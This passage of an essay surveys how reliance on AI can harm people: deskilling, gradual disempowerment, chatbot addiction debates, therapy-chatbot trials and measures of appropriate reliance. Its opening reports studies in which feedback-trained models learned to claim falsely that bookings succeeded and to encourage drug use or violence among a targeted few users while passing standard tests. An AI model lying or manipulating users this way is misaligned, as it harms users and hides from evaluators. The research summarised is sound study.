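Training on approval could also produce a chatbot that treats most people well but misleads the few who reward it for misleading them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues created such a model in simulation for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

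When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users gave it poor ratings for admitting the failure. It learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage them.

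Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy users so that only 2% rewarded encouragement. The background notes for this 2% implied they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still gave the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe the users as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model, presumably because few of their prompts resembled the ones that set off the bad behaviour.

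The fixes only partly worked. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

More recent work suggests that targeting depends on whether the model can distinguish between users who want different things. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of such users from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum.

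The original model had cleared 34% of the posters whom the forum found to be at fault. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation, and it didn't change when there were no such users in training. The trained models could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but they cleared both kinds more often. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong hardly helped at-fault posters. Clearance rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who didn't.

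When Zhang and colleagues included each user's goal in the model's training input, the model learned to tailor its judgments to that goal. It judged at least 96% of posters who wanted validation to be in the right, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with other at-fault posters.

Both studies used small models and simulated users, and nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot learned to target people in this way. But if the results carry over, a chatbot that has little information about its users will tend to flatter all of them, while one that stores information about them could learn which ones to flatter.

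### If everyone is vulnerable

Levine and colleagues' warning about a concept of vulnerability that covers everyone also applies to the design view. Helberger and colleagues report the political theorist Alyson Cole's argument that such a broad concept can "obscure the needs of specific groups and individuals".

Helberger and colleagues reply that people who share a disposition are not necessarily at equal risk. Everyone has biases that a designer could exploit, but a person who understands the technology may be much harder to fool. Xu and colleagues still use groups to identify where extra caution is needed, especially with children, but say that the response should depend on the situation.

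The reply works if it helps people choose between remedies. Cars need good brakes to protect everyone, as well as child seats because a crash can hurt children more. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and that it seriously harms 2% of the 1 million in a high-risk group and 0.1% of everyone else. It would then harm 20,000 people in the group and 99,000 outside it. A design change that halved everyone's risk would spare nearly 60,000 people, about three times as many as perfect protection for the group alone. But if the risk to everyone else were only 0.01%, the design change would spare about 15,000 people, fewer than the 20,000 spared by perfect protection for the group.

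Nobody knows which of these invented cases is closer to the truth, but a company could find out by giving randomly chosen users a less agreeable chatbot for several months and counting serious harms inside and outside the at-risk groups. If the design view is right, harm should fall both inside and outside those groups, whereas if the danger lies mainly in certain groups, nearly all of the fall should occur within them. The rarer serious harm is, the more users the trial would need, and the companies are the ones with enough users.

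## The view that relying on AI weakens human abilities

On this view, the main danger of relying on AI is that capable, healthy people gradually lose abilities they no longer use. A system that works well may make this worse, because it gives people less reason to do the work themselves. If the view is right, people who rely on AI for a long time will do worse without it, even if it was accurate and never flattered them. Much of the harm would stay hidden until the system failed or somebody had to check its work.

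### Ironies of automation

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this causes problems in industrial plants. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Most days this isn't necessary, so the operator faces the hardest problems without any recent practice.

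Experienced operators can change a process variable such as temperature smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. This kind of skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when the plant is already malfunctioning. Knowledge of the process fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for acting on the process and seeing what happens.

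Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly equipped to judge those decisions.

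People who only supervise an automated system do worse when they have to take over than people who were doing the work all along. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It happens both because the supervisors' skills fade and because they don't know what is going on when they take over. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time. This lack of awareness can affect even people whose skills haven't faded. For example, a lawyer who has a chatbot draft a contract may know the law as well as ever but be unable to explain a clause when the other side objects to it.

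AI can make taking over harder still, because it often fails without any visible sign. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) contrast AI with an MRI scanner. A radiologist who sees a patient fail to hold their breath knows the image will be unreliable, but a user often can't tell an AI system's bad outputs from its good ones. They also cite research in which drivers who trusted a self-driving system more were slower to react. Reactions did not slow when the system only nudged the steering wheel and pedal and left the person to drive.

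Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

### Moral skills and core capacities

Philosophers have applied the same reasoning to moral skills. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, compares them to the skills of machinists and artisans, which lost much of their economic value when machines took over the work. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. For example, a manager might have a chatbot write every message that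 brings an employee bad news. The messages may be kinder than her own, but she gets no better at working out what she owes the employee, and she will eventually have to deliver bad news in person.

Vallor thinks technology could also improve people's moral skills, but that market and cultural forces are not pushing it that way. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) disagrees with Vallor about how technology causes ethical deskilling. He thinks it is more likely to do so by changing what institutions can do than by stunting anyone's character. If a benefits office automated its decisions and got rid of the officials who could make exceptions, it would treat people worse even if its remaining staff were as compassionate as before.

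Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, treats the core human capacities as skills. These include reasoning, caring for other people, creating and exerting willpower. Like playing the violin, these capacities take long practice, and people learn them from others, who also teach that they are worth having. If an AI assistant plans someone's days and suggests their goals, that person can end up following plans instead of forming them. Ferdman considers this a loss even if the plans are good, just as flying to the top of Everest by helicopter does not have the value of climbing it.

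Bainbridge worries about lost skill because machines fail, whereas Ferdman thinks losing human capacities is itself a harm, because using them is part of living well. People who think living well means getting what you want can reject that premise, but they may still accept Ferdman's point that people can't realistically be expected to resist relying on AI by willpower alone. An AI assistant is always available and keeps offering more help, and willpower is one of the capacities that need practice.

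Autonomy requires competence as well as values that are a person's own, and Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI advice can damage both. In one experiment they cite, people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant moved towards its opinion, mostly without noticing the slant. They think lost competence is easier to repair, sometimes just by taking the AI away, while someone whose values have shifted may not see that anything needs repairing.

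### Sensible choices that add up badly

People who delegate work to AI may each be making a reasonable choice, even if their choices together let many more errors through. Suppose three accountants independently check accounts that an AI system has prepared, and each catches three quarters of its errors. Fewer than 2% of the errors get past all three. If one accountant gets out of practice and catches only a quarter, about 5% get through. If two do, the figure is about 14%, and if all three do, it is about 42%. The first accountant to rely on the AI saves hours of work and adds only about 3 percentage points to the share of errors missed. The others can't easily see that a colleague is out of practice, so they may reason the same way.

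Something like this may already have happened. Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes* describes research by Aalto University in Finland on an accounting firm where relying on automation had eroded the staff's competence and their ability to assess the system's output.

A group can also lose a skill when its experts retire. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Trainee doctors learn by handling increasingly hard cases under supervision. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns that if AI always provides the answer, trainees may never develop the judgment to work without it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has a similar worry about aspiring lawyers who use AI for legal analysis. These people would never have had the skill, so a study that followed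 individuals over time might find no decline even while the profession was losing the ability to check its machines. To detect this, researchers would have to compare newcomers trained with AI to those trained without it.

Employers have little reason to prevent this loss of skill on their own. A firm that trains its juniors the slow way pays the full cost, and a competitor may then hire them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that people and firms may stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the work. This "anticipatory disinvestment" makes it more likely that AI will take over the work. If the AI system later gets worse or more expensive, too few people may be left who could replace it.

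### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence in a similar way, without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without AI systems plotting to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems need them. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, so workers have money to spend and firms make what they want to buy. Even a dictator needs human soldiers and police, who might refuse an order.
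3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already show how a government can become less dependent on its citizens.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful things, such as addictive media, AI may produce them more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from AI can lobby against limits on it. Remedies can also backfire, because if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
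6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and they may struggle even to survive.

Competition can produce this outcome even if no one wants it. A firm that insists on slow human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals.

This argument is more about whether society needs people than how skilled they are. Excellent accountants would still lose influence if nobody had a reason to hire them. But the two problems may be connected. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. If the people in those teams have absorbed false beliefs or values that are not their own, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, more and more important work will reflect values that people don't hold.

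*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario are cases of two more familiar dangers, AI that doesn't do what people want and a few people holding most of the power. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who would be human. Most people might lose their influence, but presidents and the heads of AI companies would not, since they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI. The notes also argue that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

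In *Also very rough response*, a discussion of these notes, one of the paper's authors replies that someone can have formal power without real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over how the money is used. Another participant points out that kings fought to keep their power, and that Charles I was beheaded. This weakens the comparison, because the kings knew what they were losing. A better reply in the same discussion is that people who lose their savings today can still work, but people who live entirely on investments or a pension could lose everything at once.

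Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disaster include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. In Jedlička's view, people who feel threatened form coalitions and demand new policies, so a society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues consider such resistance but expect economic pressure to undermine it by influencing politics and culture.

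The critical notes also argue that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with AI's help. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme outcome, but it assumes that people will still be able to notice the problem and tell good help from bad, which are among the abilities they may be losing.

### Which lost skills matter

People who hold this view need a way to tell which lost skills matter, because if every lost skill were a harm, most useful inventions would be harmful. Sailors once found their position by measuring how high the sun or a star was above the horizon and consulting printed tables. Satellite navigation (GPS) is easier and more accurate, and most people who sail for pleasure can do without the old method. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would weaken people's memories, but the Oxford Uehiro Centre remarks that few people today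 would want to go back to a time before writing.

Fricker (2021) argues in *Should We Worry About Silicone Chip Technology De-Skilling Us?* that many skills are drudgery whose loss harms no one, but that some core skills, including navigation, matter for well-being. Ferdman, however, lists navigation with basket-weaving and coding among the skills people may be able to lose without harm. They may disagree less than it seems, since "navigation" could mean finding your way around a city or the much narrower skill of working out your position from the stars.

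| A lost skill matters if... | Verdict on navigating by the stars | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| well-being depends on it (Fricker) | It may matter, as a navigational skill | People disagree about which skills these are |
| it is a core human capacity, not a skill in one field (Ferdman) | Probably harmless | People build their capacities by practising skills, so many small losses could add up |
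| it gives people control over their decisions and values (Buijsman and colleagues) | Mostly harmless, if the sailor still chooses where to go | Many routine tasks involve decisions |
| someone needs it to check the machine or take over (implied by Bainbridge) | It matters on a ship that could lose GPS far from land | Nobody can foresee every failure |

Bainbridge's criterion is the best one for judging vulnerability because it is about what happens to people when the system goes wrong. It also means that not everyone has to keep every skill. Buijsman and colleagues think it is acceptable for a programmer to get worse at writing code alone if the programmer and the AI together do better than the programmer used to. That seems right as long as enough other people can still read the code and find its mistakes.

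How hard a skill is to get back also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this idea to whole societies. It argues that dependence on AI need not disempower people, and that they are permanently disempowered only if they also lose any realistic way to regain their influence. For individual skills, researchers could take AI away from long-time users and count the weeks of practice they need to recover. People could probably relearn to navigate by the stars fairly quickly, because the tables and instruments still exist and a few experts are enough to teach everyone else. The ability to judge whether an argument is sound may be harder to recover, because people who have lost it may not realise that they have, and they would need some of it to choose a good teacher.

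## The view that the danger is overstated

Sceptics accept that using AI harms some people. They doubt that the harm is common, that researchers have measured it well, or that it outweighs the good the same systems do for people who would otherwise get no help. Hardly anyone argues for the whole view. Philosophers, addiction researchers and doctors argue for parts of it, and some of them worry about AI in other ways. If the view is right, people who use AI should do at least as well as similar people who don't, and estimates of harm should shrink as researchers make better comparisons.

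### Exchanging one weakness for another

In the book *Human Being @ Risk* (2013), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that technology can change how people are vulnerable but can never make them invulnerable. He was replying to transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome disease, ageing and perhaps death. His earlier essay *Vulnerable Cyborgs* (2011) sets out much of the reasoning. People can be harmed because they depend on things such as their bodies, their surroundings, other people and whatever they care about. Only a being that existed in complete isolation would escape this. Technology frees people from some dependencies but brings others, and sometimes it creates a new threat directly, as when antibiotics lead to resistant bacteria. Coeckelbergh thinks each new technology creates new weak points, like Achilles' heel, so people should ask which vulnerabilities they would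 rather have.

Sceptics can take a useful rule from Coeckelbergh, which is to count the weaknesses a technology removes as well as those it adds. He was writing mainly about human enhancement and information technology, and he does not say that the dangers of AI are overstated. For example, a man who has moved abroad and asks a chatbot to explain his lease now depends on the chatbot, but before that he depended on his landlord, who had more reason to mislead him. A study that recorded only the new dependence would conclude that AI had made him more vulnerable.

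It is harder to say whether people end up less vulnerable overall. Blackford (2013), in *Book review*, agrees with Coeckelbergh that there is no neutral scale for measuring this, because reasonable people weigh harms differently. People's expectations also rise with their powers. Medieval aristocrats, for example, put up with sanitation that would appal people today. Coeckelbergh sometimes suggests that technology may increase vulnerability, but Blackford replies that if people can end up worse off by their own standards, they can also end up better off.

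Blackford's point that technology transforms vulnerability can't show that AI's dangers are overstated, because the new vulnerability is sometimes worse than the old one. Some of these changes are easy to judge without a neutral scale because the harm is of the same kind before and after. For example, the nurse's patients are better off with the dose checker, even after habit has made her own checks less careful. A companion chatbot that relieves someone's lonely evenings but leads them to lose a friendship is much harder to judge.

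In *Mark Coeckelbergh*, another review of the book, Lemmens (2014) sees a deeper danger, which is that automation and the way people adapt their thinking to digital networks may threaten the openness that makes human life human. If so, people could lose some of their ability to choose between vulnerabilities, as Coeckelbergh asks them to do.

### Addiction, attachment and heavy use

Some researchers have described heavy chatbot use as an addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, found at least four questionnaires for measuring "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and an impaired ability to function, and that research on chatbots had not provided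 this evidence. They warn that the label could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of tools that do many people good.

Criteria borrowed from drug use can make ordinary reliance on a useful tool look like a symptom. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, reports that many researchers describe chatbot dependence in terms of salience, tolerance and withdrawal. Roughly, these mean that the activity dominates a person's thoughts, they need more and more of it, and they feel bad without it. An office worker who writes reports with ChatGPT might think about it often, use it more than she did last year and get irritable during an outage, but much the same might be true of her email. To find out whether she has a problem, a researcher would need to ask whether she has tried and failed to cut down, and whether her use has harmed her.

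Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, also argues that frequent or important use is not dependence unless it comes with impaired control or harm. Of the 51 publications Yan reviewed, 22 reported original data, and Yan rated 16 of these as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan worked alone and did not keep full records of the searches, so other researchers can't easily check how the publications were chosen. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar problem in research on social media. It criticises the practice of adding up answers to questions modelled on those for drug addiction and using the total to decide who has a disorder.

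Sceptics also point to earlier alarms. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* recalls fears that radio would replace social life and that communicating by computer would ruin people's language. It also reports a survey in which exposure to news did not affect how people judged ChatGPT's impact on society, which counts against the view that the media are driving the alarm. But false alarms about radio are little evidence about chatbots, because chatbots, unlike radio, respond to the person using them.

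"Attachment" has a different drawback as a name for harm, because attachment is normal. According to attachment theory, people naturally seek closeness to someone who makes them feel safe. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a review of research on companion chatbots, concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder.

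Others think the comparison with addiction is sound. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that chatbots share several features with established behavioural addictions, such as constant availability and quick, personal feedback. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes users' grief, anger and distress, resembling withdrawal, after the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play. But people also grieve when they lose something they valued, so distress alone doesn't show that these users were addicted.

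Chatbot use can badly harm a person who doesn't meet the clinical definition of any disorder. A student could fail a course after months of late-night role-play, for example. Neuroscience News reports an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. Some said they felt anxious when they tried to quit, or that their work, studies or relationships had suffered. The researchers chose posts about addiction, so we can't tell from them how common these problems are.

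Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) expresses extreme worry about chatbots and compares AI companies to drug cartels, yet it says it is "far too early" to add chatbot disorders to the diagnostic manuals. It recommends that clinicians start asking about chatbots now whenever a patient develops new symptoms or gets worse. This approach seems right, since doctors can ask about chatbot use, and companies can change their products, before a diagnosis exists.

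### Trials in which chatbots helped

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College and trained on examples of evidence-based psychotherapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults, recruited through online advertisements, who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to receive access to Therabot and the other 104 to a waiting list. Over four weeks, the first group spent an average of just over six hours with the chatbot and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

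Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Some of these users would probably have improved anyway, so the better evidence is that all three groups of patients improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list, both after four weeks and after eight.

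A waiting list is a weak comparison. People who get an app may feel better because they expect to, or because writing about their feelings every day helps, regardless of who or what replies. Heinz and colleagues call for trials that compare Therabot with another active treatment. But sceptics about the danger can fairly reply that a waiting list is what many patients face. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

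The trial had safeguards that ordinary chatbot users lack. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, a rate that would mean more than 140,000 interventions for a million similar users. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The researchers warn that generative AI can be dangerous to people in crisis if no clinician is overseeing it. Two of them have also founded a company to bring Therabot to the public, which is another reason to want trials by other teams.

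Other therapy chatbots have produced smaller or less consistent benefits. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found that depressive symptoms consistently fell in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed. The earliest randomised trial compared students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks with students who only received information. Depression scores were about 0.44 standard deviations lower in the Woebot group, which would make the average Woebot user less depressed than roughly two-thirds of the comparison group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

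These trials show that a chatbot can make distressed people less vulnerable, at least for a few weeks. The results may not hold for general-purpose chatbots, which weren't designed for therapy.

### The case that AI will make doctors better

In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will raise clinicians' skills. Their article, written mainly by orthopaedic surgeons, is expert opinion supported by a selection of studies. They expect doctors to learn from AI because doctors have to review each suggestion and then accept or overrule it. They also expect AI to take over paperwork, which would leave doctors more time for patients and difficult decisions. They think medicine will eventually follow mathematics, where calculators took over routine sums and people moved on to harder problems.

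The article cites a study in which trainee radiologists used an AI tool to score lung disease on chest X-rays. They made significantly fewer errors, agreed with each other 22% more and stayed alert to the tool's mistakes. This is good news for patients, but it only shows how the trainees performed with the tool. To show that their own skill had grown, someone would have to test them again without it.

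There is modest evidence so far that AI reduces doctors' paperwork. In a trial with 238 doctors, one AI note-taking tool cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, and another made no significant difference. Doctors who used either tool reported less exhaustion from work.

Oettl and colleagues think deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine does a whole task by itself. The nurse seems to be a counterexample, because her checking gets worse while she is still formally in charge of every dose. They do acknowledge the danger that trainees never learn the basics, which they call "never-skilling" and consider worse than deskilling.

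### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust AI too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People often forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's, perhaps because they expect machines to be perfect. They tend to be warier when the stakes are high or the question is moral, and less wary when they can adjust the result themselves. In some experiments, though, people prefer the algorithm's advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm appreciation.

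Distrusting AI can do as much harm as relying on it too much. If the nurse sees the dose checker make one bad mistake and stops using it, she goes back to six errors a year, twice the three she let through when she had grown used to the AI and checked it less carefully. A warning that makes her suspicious of every answer can also do harm. Suppose she checks carefully again and only one of the AI's four errors gets past her, but she also wrongly overrules 2% of its 196 correct answers. That adds about four errors, for a total of about five, so her patients would have been safer without the warning. A good safeguard has to help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

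Aversion offers little protection against flattery, however. People are suspicious of a machine that contradicts them, but a sycophantic chatbot tells them what they already think. The same nurse might ignore the dose checker at work but believe everything a chatbot tells her about her marriage. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable advice swayed people about equally whether they thought an AI or a person had written it.

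### Where the four views part

The four views lead to different expectations on seven points:

- Noticing errors: sceptics expect most people to learn when to doubt an AI system. People who worry about lost abilities expect them to notice less the longer they use it, even if the system improves.
- Skill loss: if reliance weakens abilities, unaided performance should fall after long use of accurate AI. Sceptics expect people to swap old skills for more useful ones.
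- Emotional dependence: those who focus on at-risk groups think lonely people bring their need with them to the chatbot. Supporters of the design view think the product can create that need, and sceptics suspect that much of it is ordinary heavy use.
- Mental crises: the question is whether chatbots worsen delusions and suicidal thoughts mainly in people who were already ill, or can also tip others into a crisis. Sceptics add that, with so many users, some crises will coincide with chatbot use by chance.
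- Manipulation: on the design view, training and commercial pressure can produce systems that exploit almost anyone. Sceptics doubt that AI is much better at this than salespeople and advertisers already are.
- Measurement: sceptics blame loose questionnaires and self-selected users for the most alarming figures. Their opponents reply that slow or private harms are easy to miss.
- Responsibility: protecting at-risk groups calls for rules such as age limits, while the design view puts the burden on companies. People who fear skill loss also want employers and schools to preserve practice, and sceptics would leave more to users, because restrictions can cut people off from help.

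## Do people notice when AI misleads them?

The four views predict different things about who will catch an AI system's mistakes, and when. If the danger is mainly to certain groups, the people who miss errors should mostly be inexperienced or otherwise easy to sway. If design creates the danger, a company should be able to help the same people catch more errors by changing how the system presents its advice. People who worry that users will lose abilities expect them to catch fewer errors over time, while sceptics expect them to catch more. Researchers have tested the first two predictions far more than the last two.

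### Following bad advice and missing what the system missed

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to in clinical work. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to act because the system did not prompt it. Suppose an AI system summarises a therapy session and rates the client "low risk". The psychologist makes a commission error if she accepts the rating even though she heard the client talk about suicide. She makes an omission error if the client only hinted at suicide and she never asks about it because the summary left the hint out.

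Omission errors are harder to study than commission errors, because nothing on the screen shows when the person should have acted. Researchers can study commission errors by giving people wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

If a person and an AI system both give the right answer, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore compare people's answers before and after they see the advice. They look only at cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, and calculate two rates:

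- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who followed every suggestion would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while someone who ignored them all would score 0% and 100%.

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, and an AI system gets 85 right. The person then sees the AI's advice and can revise each answer.

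| Who is right at first | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Only the AI | 25 | Switches in 20 | 20 |
| Only the person | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 5 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 84 |

This person's relative AI reliance is 80% and their relative self-reliance is 40%. Their score rises from 70 to 84, so the AI helps them a lot overall. But in the 15 cases where the AI is wrong, their errors rise from 5 to 11 because they give up six right answers.

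Overall accuracy does not show this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, while ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The person in the example just misses this standard, since the AI alone would score 85, but would meet it by holding firm in six of the ten cases instead of four.

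As with the nurse's dose checker, the extra errors matter more if the AI gets worse. Suppose a faulty update leaves the AI right in only 55 cases, 45 that the person also gets right and ten that the person gets wrong. If the person still switches to the AI's answer or keeps their own at the same rates, they will score 63, worse than the 70 they would get alone.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people use a chatbot that is often wrong. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

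In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. They followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

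In Shaw and Nave's study, people working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when an engineer uses a calculator.

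The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. People working alone got more than half the questions wrong, and many of them probably gave the same tempting answers as the chatbot. Participants did not answer alone before consulting it, so nobody can tell how many gave up a right answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. It also averages in questions on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference on those, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where people consulted it.

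It is also hard to tell surrender from reasonable trust. Chatbots normally solve puzzles this simple, and participants had no reason to expect one to fail half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But participants did not seem to notice that anything was wrong. Those with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it), and their confidence did not fall significantly as it gave them more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who see AI advice are also less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

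A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

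This supports the sceptics' expectation that people can learn when to doubt AI, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy a lot. Payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% when people answered without AI, but only from 30.7% to 45.5% when the AI was wrong, so the gap between the two didn't shrink. People also rarely get such quick feedback in ordinary life, and someone who takes bad career advice from a chatbot may not find out for years.

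### People who said they checked

Many users believe that they check AI's work, but this belief is a poor predictor of whether they will catch a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people, most of them frequent AI users, realistic tasks to do with AI agents, such as choosing the best job candidate or planning a trip. Each person did three tasks, and in every one the researchers had tampered with the agent so that it would mislead the user.

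Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI's work, and about as many felt confident they could spot problems. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. Among the 183 people who saw only a fixed disclaimer, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% correctly identified the problem. The paper presents these figures as shares of participants, but they seem to be averages across tasks, because it also lists 85 of the 303 participants as having noticed a problem.

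People who said they often checked AI's work noticed problems 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for people who said they checked less often. Some may have been checking the wrong things. One participant trusted the AI with the logic and looked only for "simple syntax errors". Another compared the first few results with the source and, when they matched, trusted the rest. Knowing a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous of the nine, but noticed the problem in it only 7.3% of the time.

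Participants who doubted the agent's answers during a task noticed problems 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those who trusted the answers more. Noticing a problem would itself make someone trust the agent less, so this difference doesn't show that distrust protects people.

### Does experience help?

Experienced people are harder to mislead when the question is in their own field, although they are far from immune. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

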